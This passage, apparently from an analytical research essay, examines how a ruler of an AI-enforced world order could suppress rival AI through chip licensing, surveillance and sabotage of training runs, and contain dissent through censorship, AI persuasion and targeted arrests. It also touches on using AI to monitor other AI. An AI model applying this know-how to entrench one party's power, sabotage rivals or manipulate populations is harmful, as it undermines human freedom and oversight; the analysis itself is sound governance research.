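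In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give several reasons why a dominant institution might suppress rival AI. If the institution relies on AI to monitor other AI, the monitors may not understand what a more capable system intends or what its actions will lead to. The institution might therefore have to keep its own AI at the cutting edge, possibly by banning anything better. Or it might have chosen a weaker kind of AI for its more stable goals, in which case a superior system in anyone else's hands would threaten the institution.

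The remaining reason to suppress rival AI is the threat of weapons of mass destruction. An institution that keeps copies of everything important all over the world could survive anything short of worldwide destruction, but preventing worldwide destruction might take extensive surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that every civilisation hoping to avoid imminent destruction would have to deal with such threats. So part of the cost of suppressing rival AI would exist even without an imposed order and should not be attributed to it.

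### What a ruler could control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments control advanced AI chips as they control enriched uranium. They want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and oppose any state's attempt to monopolise the technology. But a ruler who already dominated the world could use the same controls to stop anyone else from building rival AI.

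Chip production is the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because only a few companies can make chips good enough for the most advanced models, and Taiwan is central to the supply. Whoever controls the factories decides who gets new chips. Chips already sold are harder to track. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check that the chips were still at their recorded locations, and would verify that owners had scrapped the ones they declared obsolete.

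Large data centres are nearly as conspicuous. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily spot undeclared ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says a rival state could also track a big project through its energy use, its suppliers and its researchers' activity. A project running on only a few machines would be much harder to detect.

Firmware, the software built into a chip, might help with small sites. A chip could estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it had been smuggled abroad. That would identify the country but not the building, so it would be of little use to a ruler of every country. He would gain more from chips that need their cryptographic licences renewed periodically and connect only to approved chips, because outlaws couldn't then easily join thousands of stolen chips into a cluster.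 Hendrycks and colleagues admit that none of this would be perfectly secure. Licensing would also let whoever ran the system switch off much of the world's computing, and a hacker who broke in might be able to do the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main uncertainty about threats of this kind is cybersecurity, since centralised power might allow some hacks to cause worldwide damage that a more decentralised world would escape.

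Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are very hard to observe. A trillion-parameter model's weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security good enough to stop terrorists and disaffected employees, but consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Doing so could take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the researchers. Someone with stolen weights still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than were needed to train it.

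Research is harder still to contain, because a good idea may take only a paragraph to explain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how companies have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Researchers are easier to find than ideas, and a ruler could employ them or watch them using the methods in the last section. But their knowledge can still get out. Katzke and Futerman note that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

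Controlling chips also gives some control over research. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances in AI methods and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have found them on small models and scaled them up. Outlaws with few chips might therefore struggle to discover the next big improvement, although they could still use it once somebody else had found it.

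### From a data centre to a single card

Computing power is thus the most promising thing to control, but the amount a rival needs to reach a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms become more efficient. A ruler who wants to prevent that capability has to look for smaller and smaller projects.

Suppose he decides that nobody else may have a model that today takes 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A single graphics card performing 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of Nvidia's H100, does roughly 3 × 10^22 in a year. The training run would therefore take one card about 3,200 years. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, the number of card-years after t years is

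3,200 / r^t

which reaches one when t = ln 3,200 / ln r. At a threefold annual fall, that takes 7.3 years. At a sixfold fall, it takes 4.5.

The run becomes hard to detect well before that. Finishing it in three months today would take about 13,000 cards. If each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 19 megawatts, and an inspector could easily find it. If the number of cards needed falls threefold each year, after five years the same job would take 52 cards and about 80 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use.

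The calculation assumes that the card runs at full speed all year, but real training runs achieve much less. At 40% of full speed, the single-card date comes ten months later at the threefold rate and six months later at the sixfold rate. The calculation also assumes that the model fits in one card's memory, which a large model wouldn't. The outlaw also needs good training data and access to each new method, which he might not get if the ruler bans research or keeps the results secret. Finally, 10^26 is a round number with no special connection to the point where AI becomes dangerous.

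Cheaper hardware would bring the date closer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, today's price of one card would buy enough computing for the run in 5.9 years instead of 7.3. A ruler who controls the chip factories could stop the hardware gains, but he couldn't withdraw a better algorithm in the same way.

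The most doubtful assumption is that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that methods improved efficiency about 3,360-fold over a decade for large runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. At the slower rate, about 1.35-fold a year, it would take 27 years for the job to fit on one card. That estimate is too long, because a card-year of computation is about three million times larger than those tiny runs. But gains may slow as the job shrinks, and then the estimates of 4.5 and 7.3 years would both be too short.

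### How fast is the requirement falling?

Estimates of the annual fall differ too much for a ruler to rely on any one of them. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which examined language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold by a different route. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then fitted the equation

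C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F the number of operations used to train it, k the benefit of extra computation, and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

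The result depends heavily on which models k is taken from. The first two LLaMA generations give fivefold and fourfold falls, but LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that the rate is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output, because the computation used to train them understates the total computation behind them. But an outlaw would have no reason to avoid distillation, and if he can get enough answers from the ruler's AI, he can benefit from computation that the ruler paid for.

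The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has published much higher figures. Using models from 2023 to 2025, its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the cost of matching a level of capability somebody has already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the main training run. This is close to what a ruler needs to know, because an outlaw doesn't have to be first. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the post overestimates this kind of progress, but accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score might have fallen 16-fold to 26-fold a year. Models can improve faster on tests than in the abilities a ruler would fear.

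At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold. One estimate measures the cost of running models, and the other three measure the cost of training them.

| Annual fall in requirements | Basis | Years until 100 cards can do the job in a year | Years until one card can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.8 | 8.8 |
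| 3-fold | The 2024 study by Ho and others | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low figure | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high figure | 0.8 | 2.0 |

All five rows share the idealisations above. I put little weight on the last row, but even at the slowest rate, a ruler has under four years before a hundred cards are enough.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the improvement might come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, a ruler would have to guard datasets as well as research, and people can copy datasets as easily as weights.

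Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give another indication of how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. If that correction applied to Epoch's index, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

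These lags mean that if a ruler took power tomorrow and banned all further training, people all over the world would already have copies of models less than a year behind the best. He would have to find those copies, control the chips that run them, or put up with them. The lags can't be used to predict how well an outlaw would do under a ban, because the companies that release open models work legally, with large budgets and many chips, and an outlaw would have neither their money nor their data centres.

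### Matching the leader and causing a catastrophe

Cheaper training helps the ruler too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone get more performance for the same money. A ruler who spends far more than anyone else therefore discovers new capabilities first, and by the time others catch up with his old model, he has a better one.

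The equation of Ho and colleagues makes this easy to see. If the ruler and an outlaw use equally good methods, b is the same for both and cancels out. The ruler's lead is then

k ln (F_ruler / F_outlaw)

which depends only on how much more computation he uses. If he uses 10,000 times as much, his lead is 0.168 × 9.2, or about 1.55 units, roughly one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale. Better methods raise both models and leave the lead unchanged. If the ruler also expands his training runs fivefold a year, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the recent growth rate for the largest models, his lead grows by another 0.27 units annually.

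So an outlaw who must match the ruler's AI to do any harm may never succeed, however cheap training becomes, because the capability he needs keeps rising as his own improves. But an outlaw who only wants to cause mass destruction needs a fixed level of capability. Suppose the ruler's present model is just capable enough to help someone do this. With b rising by 0.297 a year, an outlaw with one ten-thousandth of the ruler's computation would reach that level in about 5.2 years. He wouldn't need to match the ruler's newest model, which would be far better by then.

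The ruler's better models may protect people from some of this outlaw's weapons but not others. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders in AI to have some success in cybersecurity, because they can find weaknesses before someone with a worse model does and can run many more copies. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

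Some dangerous tools may need very little computation. DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. They think similar biological design tools could play an important role in making bioweapons. The card in the earlier example could do that many operations in 28 hours, so limits on training runs would never catch such a project. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a ruler might do better to control those. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that companies that make DNA to order already screen for attempts to obtain dangerous pathogens.

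The two thresholds also require very different standards of enforcement. If 100 groups try to build a banned system and the ruler has a 99% chance of catching each one, his chance of stopping them all is only 37%. With 1,000 groups, it is below one in 10,000. He can tolerate missing one if a group must match him to be dangerous, since he will probably have time to find it later, but not if any single group could cause a catastrophe. As training gets cheaper, more groups can try, so he would have to catch a growing share of them to keep the danger constant.

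The ruler can also lose his relative lead. If his AI reaches a performance ceiling, the outlaw can catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve. A thief could also copy the ruler's model weights and skip training.

A more dramatic possibility is that AI systems start improving AI methods by themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software improvements alone can produce further improvements at an accelerating pace, limits on hardware won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. An outlaw with a small hidden cluster might then overtake a careful ruler. The University of Chicago team found that the biggest past advances needed large experiments, which makes this less likely. A ruler who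 let his own systems improve AI methods would also have far more hardware for it than the outlaw.

Research that keeps the ruler ahead, however, can also help his rivals. An outlaw might steal any improvement his researchers make, and each one brings the absolute threshold closer for anyone who gets hold of it. If the ruler stops research to avoid this, the requirements for reaching that threshold fall more slowly, but his lead stops growing and any secret project has longer to catch up. A ruler who mainly fears a coup by a superior AI would continue the research, while one who mainly fears engineered plagues would have good reason to stop.

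### States that fight back

States are the rivals most able to resist, and they can act before an AI-enforced order exists. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state sought AI dominance, others would sabotage it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the other side would destroy them in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying. They think a single unpatched flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would usually be enough for this. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or blackmailed employees corrupt a model's data or weights. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice the attack. Above that are open cyberattacks on power and cooling, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state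 could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but they estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also still sabotage the site during construction.

A ruler could use the same ladder to suppress other people's AI. Secretly sabotaging a training run is much cheaper than occupying a country, and it provokes less anger if nobody can prove who did it. But sabotage works best against large projects that train a few important models in known places. It would be much less useful against the 52 cards in the earlier example, because the attacker would first have to find them.

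*The Manhattan Trap* argues that seeking dominance is dangerous for the state that tries it. Katzke and Futerman start from the usual case for racing, which assumes that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true and other states know it, they have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. Rivals can keep up by stealing the project's results if their spies can get in, but otherwise they may decide that only force will stop it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Their argument depends on assumptions they adopt without defending, and a state that didn't notice the danger, or doubted it, wouldn't attack.

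Other writers doubt that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence at all. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even very advanced AI won't let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike. The attacker couldn't rehearse the strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. If Fearon is right, a country could lead the world in AI and still be unable to invade a nuclear power that refused to give up its own AI programme. It would have to tolerate that programme, sabotage it discreetly or risk losing cities. Fearon's main worry is that AI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, which is the absolute threshold discussed earlier.

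Karl Mueller, another contributor, observes that leaders act on what they believe. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may still attack. So even someone with no prospect of ruling the world could provoke a war by appearing to try.

The same difficulty affects plans to suppress AI for everyone's good. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that decisively changes humanity's prospects, such as preventing anyone from building an AI that would kill everybody. His standard example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is an AI system that destroys all the world's graphics processors. He uses it to illustrate how much power such an act would take, and says he would not actually do it.

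Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, objected the same year that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a company intends to shut down all its competitors by force, everyone else has reason to treat it as a threat, and cooperation on safety becomes harder. Critch would rather have developers demonstrate the dangers and let outside institutions act on them. Yudkowsky's side can reply that governments may not act in time, and that being treated as a threat is better than extinction. That reply depends on believing both that a catastrophe is near and that the company could control the AI it used.

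Even a successful pivotal act of this kind would need repeating. Destroying every graphics processor would leave the factories, the engineers and the published research. If rebuilding the industry took five years and efficiency improved threefold a year, a rival would then need less than 0.5% as many processors as before. To make the result last, the actor would have to keep control of chip production and keep searching for hidden projects, which amounts to ruling at least that part of the world.

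### An agreed limit

States could also restrain AI by agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because each expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

A hypothetical example illustrates the pressure to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will then build. But if inspections could reduce the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back. Beijing could reason in the same way about Washington.

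Researchers disagree about whether inspections could achieve this. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that a treaty without verification would be worthless. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon's essay, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different, for example through distinct hardware, and reward members with access to markets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, a condition under which verification has worked before.

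These views conflict less if the size of the project matters. A training run on hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to pass off as a customer-service system, while one on 50 chips could look like almost anything. Verification should therefore be easiest now and get harder as training becomes more efficient and needs fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises monitoring either a growing amount of computing or a large amount from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that examines a site's code and reports only whether the site complies, which might help protect the site's secrets.

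So whether a limit is agreed or imposed, its enforcers would eventually have to deal with small groups that ignore it. The enforcers would get more help if the limit were agreed. States that signed willingly would declare their data centres, admit inspectors and use their own police against outlaws. Inspections would reassure them that others were complying, much as tax enforcement reassures honest taxpayers. They would also have less reason to sabotage anyone, since no signatory would be on its way to ruling the rest. A ruler who imposed a ban would lack most of this help, and officials in the countries he policed might be hiding projects themselves. However, he could act at once without anyone's consent, whereas negotiations may take longer than the few years before a dangerous run fits on a hundred cards. To get the help that an agreed limit brings, he would have to let foreign inspectors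 into his own data centres and accept the same limit on his own AI.

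## Containing dissent

Most people who rejected an AI-enforced order would complain about the ruler, pass on news he disliked, and perhaps gather in a square to see how many others agreed, but they would never train a rival model or build a weapon. Dictators have usually tried to stop all such dissent, but a ruler with machines that reliably obeyed him might have less reason to.

### Whether ideas threaten the ruler

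Dictators restrict ideas largely because their soldiers, officials and workers might come to believe them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would have little need to restrict ideas because its essential supporters would be loyal AI systems. They allow two partial exceptions. One is knowledge that would help people build weapons of mass destruction or rival AI. The other, which they think unlikely, is that some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, so the institution would have to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments.

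The argument is convincing for a ruler who has automated his army and economy and wants only to stay in power. It is weaker for the years before automation is complete, when power-station engineers could still strike and soldiers could still mutiny. It also assumes that he doesn't care about people's beliefs for their own sake. *AGI and Lock-in* lists reverence for a particular religion among the goals that could be preserved far into the future, and a ruler with that goal would have to police belief even if unbelievers were harmless. Many rulers have had such goals. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe.

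A ruler who let people change the system by voting would have another reason to care about ideas, because he would have to either accept whatever voters came to believe or shape their beliefs before they voted. Ideas can also motivate violence. If one person could use some weapon to kill millions, then anyone who persuaded a hundred others that humanity deserves it would leave the police with a hundred more potential attackers to find.

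### What Chinese censors remove

China provides the best evidence on what a powerful government chooses to censor. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before censors could remove them, then checked later whether each post had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed roughly 13% of posts overall, usually within a day. They removed 24% of posts on topics that the researchers had expected to be highly sensitive, and 16% on the least sensitive topics.

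The pattern was much sharper during sudden surges of discussion. King and colleagues found 87 surges, traced each to an event, and compared the share of posts that censors removed during the surge with the share they removed at other times. For events that might bring people together outside government control, such as a protest or Ai Weiwei's arrest, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news. Censors were no more likely to remove scathing criticism of the state and its leaders than other posts.

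Some of the most heavily censored posts contained no criticism. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about it. On a local website in Wenzhou, they removed every post supporting an environmental campaigner, even though the central government backed him. They probably did so because he had a record of organising people.

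The method can't detect what people decided not to write, posts that keyword filters blocked before publication, or the effect of arresting bloggers. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation with other researchers' view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The data also come from before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. Under him, according to *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, the authorities have cracked down on subversive speech online, which suggests that a government can tolerate a good deal of complaint for a while and later suppress it.

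Tolerating complaint can show a ruler which officials are failing and which towns are unhappy. It also used to save labour, because censors had to read posts by hand. In 2011 a single Chinese website might employ up to 1,000 of them, since no software was accurate enough to replace them. Language models could now do much of that reading, so an AI-enforced order could censor far more than China did. But a ruler with a loyal robotic army would also have less to fear from crowds, so he could safely allow much more dissent.

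### News that few people look for

Censorship may not need to be thorough to work. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked their reading, beliefs and behaviour over 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news. Some students also received temporary incentives to read it, and they kept reading it after the incentives ended.

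The news changed what those students knew and wanted. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that they were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. (These are relative increases, so 64% is not the share of students who thought about leaving.)

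The students passed on little of what they had learned, which limits how far a banned fact can spread. If each person who learns the fact tells r others on average, and those people do the same, 100 initial readers eventually produce 100/(1 − r) informed people. That is 125 people when r is 0.2 and 1,000 when r is 0.9. If r exceeds one, the news keeps spreading until there is no one left to tell. Chen and Yang fitted their own model to the experiment and concluded that Chinese censorship might survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to the open internet. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long thought of censorship only in terms of the supply of information, and needed to think about demand as well.

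Students in the capital may differ from everyone else, and planning to study abroad is a much smaller step than joining a revolt. Still, the results suggest that a ruler can tolerate leaks in censorship as long as few people look for them, and should worry more about events that make people curious. If a few months of encouragement produced a lasting habit of reading foreign news, a lost war or a poisoned water supply might create the same habit in many people at once.

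### Clinics or arrests

A ruler can also give people less to complain about. In the theory set out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), a successful protest needs radicals to organise it and moderates to make up the numbers. A dictator who can't tell them apart spends money on public services for everyone, which keeps the moderates from joining a protest but doesn't win over the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on services.

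Some invented numbers show when he would switch. Suppose a county has a million people, of whom 1,000 are radicals, and that services good enough to keep the moderates at home cost $50 a person, or $50 million in all. Detaining a suspect costs $10,000. If a fraction q of suspects are really radicals, the police have to detain 1,000/q people to get all of them, which costs

$10 million / q

Arrests cost $1 billion when q is 1%, which is much more than the services, but $20 million when q is 50%, which is less. The two costs are equal when q is 20%, so the ruler would start to prefer arrests while four out of five of the people he detained were still harmless.

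Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system for the Chinese police that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests in counties that had finished the system with changes over the same period in counties that hadn't. Where the system was in place, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also spent less on welfare, farming and other public goods. The results held when Xu allowed for the possibility that counties with more unrest had adopted the system earlier.

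Fixed budgets could explain part of this. A county that pays for more police out of a fixed budget has less left for clinics, whatever its officials think about radicals and moderates. The theory also applies only to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income. An AI-enforced order might resemble an oil state, because its income would come from machines rather than taxpayers, and it could then afford both clinics and surveillance. But Xu concludes that in dictatorships, better information for the government makes citizens worse off. If Xu is right, good surveillance would remove one of a selfish ruler's main reasons for paying for the clinics.

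### Talking people round

Arrests leave people's opinions unchanged or make them worse. A ruler who wants people to agree with him has to persuade them, and AI has recently become better at this than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

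| Persuader | Immediate shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions themselves and could win up to £1,000. The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the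 fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7.

Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months of the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

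A ruler could repeat the conversation. If the AI's effect fades at a constant rate over ten months, it halves every 3.6 months, and about 10.7 of the 12.9 points remain after one month. A monthly conversation that restored the original effect would therefore keep opinion between about 11 and 13 points from where it started. The AI would write about 1,900 words, or 2,400 tokens, in each conversation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, monthly conversations with 8 billion people would cost about $2.3 billion a year, less than half the lowest estimate for reading everything people say. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect, add to it or irritate people.

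Getting people to take part would probably be harder than paying for the conversations. The experiments' participants were volunteers paid to talk to a stranger about ordinary British policy questions. They might have been less open to a compulsory monthly talk about why they should accept a ruler they never chose. A subtler ruler could build the persuasion into the assistants people already use for work and company. If he had suppressed rival AI, he would also have an advantage that the experiments didn't include, since no equally fast system would be arguing the other side.

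The experiments also measured whether people changed their minds about a policy, not whether they came to feel a duty to obey. An imposed order needs people to feel that duty if persuasion is to make it less reliant on threats.

### Fear and hidden opposition

Fear can silence people without persuading them. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for cases where people publicly state views they don't hold because of social or political pressure. This misleads the ruler, as it misled Ceauşescu, and hides his opponents from one another, so each may believe that almost everyone else supports the regime.

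The opponents' ignorance of one another explains how an apparently secure regime can collapse within weeks. Imagine ten people who all privately want the ruler gone. Each will protest only when enough of the others are already protesting, and the numbers they need are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Suppose one of ten people is willing to protest alone, but nobody else will join until there are at least two protesters. The protest stops at one person. If one of the people who needed two others has a bad day at work and now needs only one, that person joins the first. A third person then joins them, and so on until all ten are in the street. Nobody's opinion of the ruler has changed, and even the most careful observer would have counted only one protester the day before.

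These instruments act on different parts of the chain. Censorship stops the second person from learning about the first. Benefits raise the number of companions each person needs. Arrests break the chain. If the police remove the person who needs three others, three people protest and the next, who needs four, stays at home. A ruler therefore gains a lot from identifying the right individuals. The chain also explains why Chinese censors might worry more about a salt rumour than about an insult to a minister.

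Xu argues that digital surveillance solves the ruler's half of the problem by showing him what individuals really think. It should help when people don't know or don't remember that he is listening. Once they know, they can falsify their preferences in private too. Suppose 40% of the population opposes the ruler and 90% of opponents guard their speech even at home. Surveillance will find opposition in 4% of the population. If he then makes punishments harsher and 95% of opponents guard their speech, it will find only 2%, and opposition will seem to have halved even though nobody has changed their mind.

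Falsified data could also mislead the software. A model trained on police files to recognise disloyalty will predict whom the police would suspect, which isn't the same as who is disloyal. The larger number of arrests in Xu's counties could mean that police were finding real radicals, or only that the system gave them more suspects. Some of what the ruler most needs to know isn't in any recording, because a person who would join a protest of nine people may not know it until he sees one.

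A ruler could get more honest information from secret ballots, anonymous surveys or a habit of leaving criticism unpunished. But these work only if people believe he isn't watching, and a ruler who makes everyone wear a camera will have trouble convincing them of that. East Germany collapsed after mass protests in 1989 despite the Stasi's many informers.

Unarmed crowds could not overthrow a ruler whose machines kept obeying him, but a sudden mass protest could still force him to choose between giving in and hurting a great many people.

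### When repression creates opponents

Repression can also make people angry enough to resist. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022), Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski used once-secret files from communist Poland and found that communities with secret police officers held more protests, though they committed less sabotage. The police might have sent officers where they expected trouble, so the study used the Church's assignment of priests to parishes. Some priests secretly worked for the police, and where they were assigned had little to do with how rebellious a community already was. Hager and Krakowski argue that surveillance angered people and gave them a reason to show openly which side they were on, which made it easier to organise.

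Anger over an arrest can undo its effect in the ten-person example. With the fourth person in jail, three people were protesting, and the next would join only once four others were. If the arrest makes everyone still at home willing to join with one fewer companion, that next person joins, the remaining five follow, and the protest grows from three people to nine.

The effect of repression seems to depend on its timing and target. According to Xu, Sullivan found in Guatemalan police records that the government could destroy opposition groups by repeatedly attacking their secret organising, but that repressing open protests provoked more dissent. AI surveillance would favour attacking secret organising because it could find organisers before any protest began.

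Surveillance by machines might also cause less anger than the Polish kind, since no neighbour or priest has to betray anyone. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) assume that people react to surveillance by weighing its risks against its benefits. They ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to examine how knowing that the state wanted to control people affected acceptance of four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. Such surveys measure only what people say they would accept, and people living under state surveillance may misstate their views on it to a stranger.

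In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković responds to Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone in case a few would destroy civilisation. He objects that the number of such people isn't fixed. Global surveillance and policing could gradually become totalitarian, which would radicalise more people, and the increased danger would then seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel can supply a hypothesis, but it can't establish how often this happens. Ćirković still accepts that something like Bostrom's Panopticon could be necessary if the world turns out to be unlucky enough.

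A rough condition shows how large the effect would have to be. If surveillance catches a fraction c of would-be destroyers but multiplies their number by m, it makes the world more dangerous when

m(1 − c) > 1

If c, the share of would-be destroyers who are caught, is 99%, their number would have to rise more than a hundredfold to outweigh the benefit, which seems unlikely. If c is 50%, doubling their number would cancel the benefit. A much smaller increase could also cancel the benefit of tightening a system that already works well. Raising c from 99% to 99.5% halves the number who escape, so the ruler would gain nothing if the extra intrusion also doubled the number of would-be destroyers. Ćirković would rather put more effort into deradicalising people, and suspects that those who turned violent in opposition to tyranny may be easier to deradicalise because they began with a moral objection.

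### Citizens designed to agree

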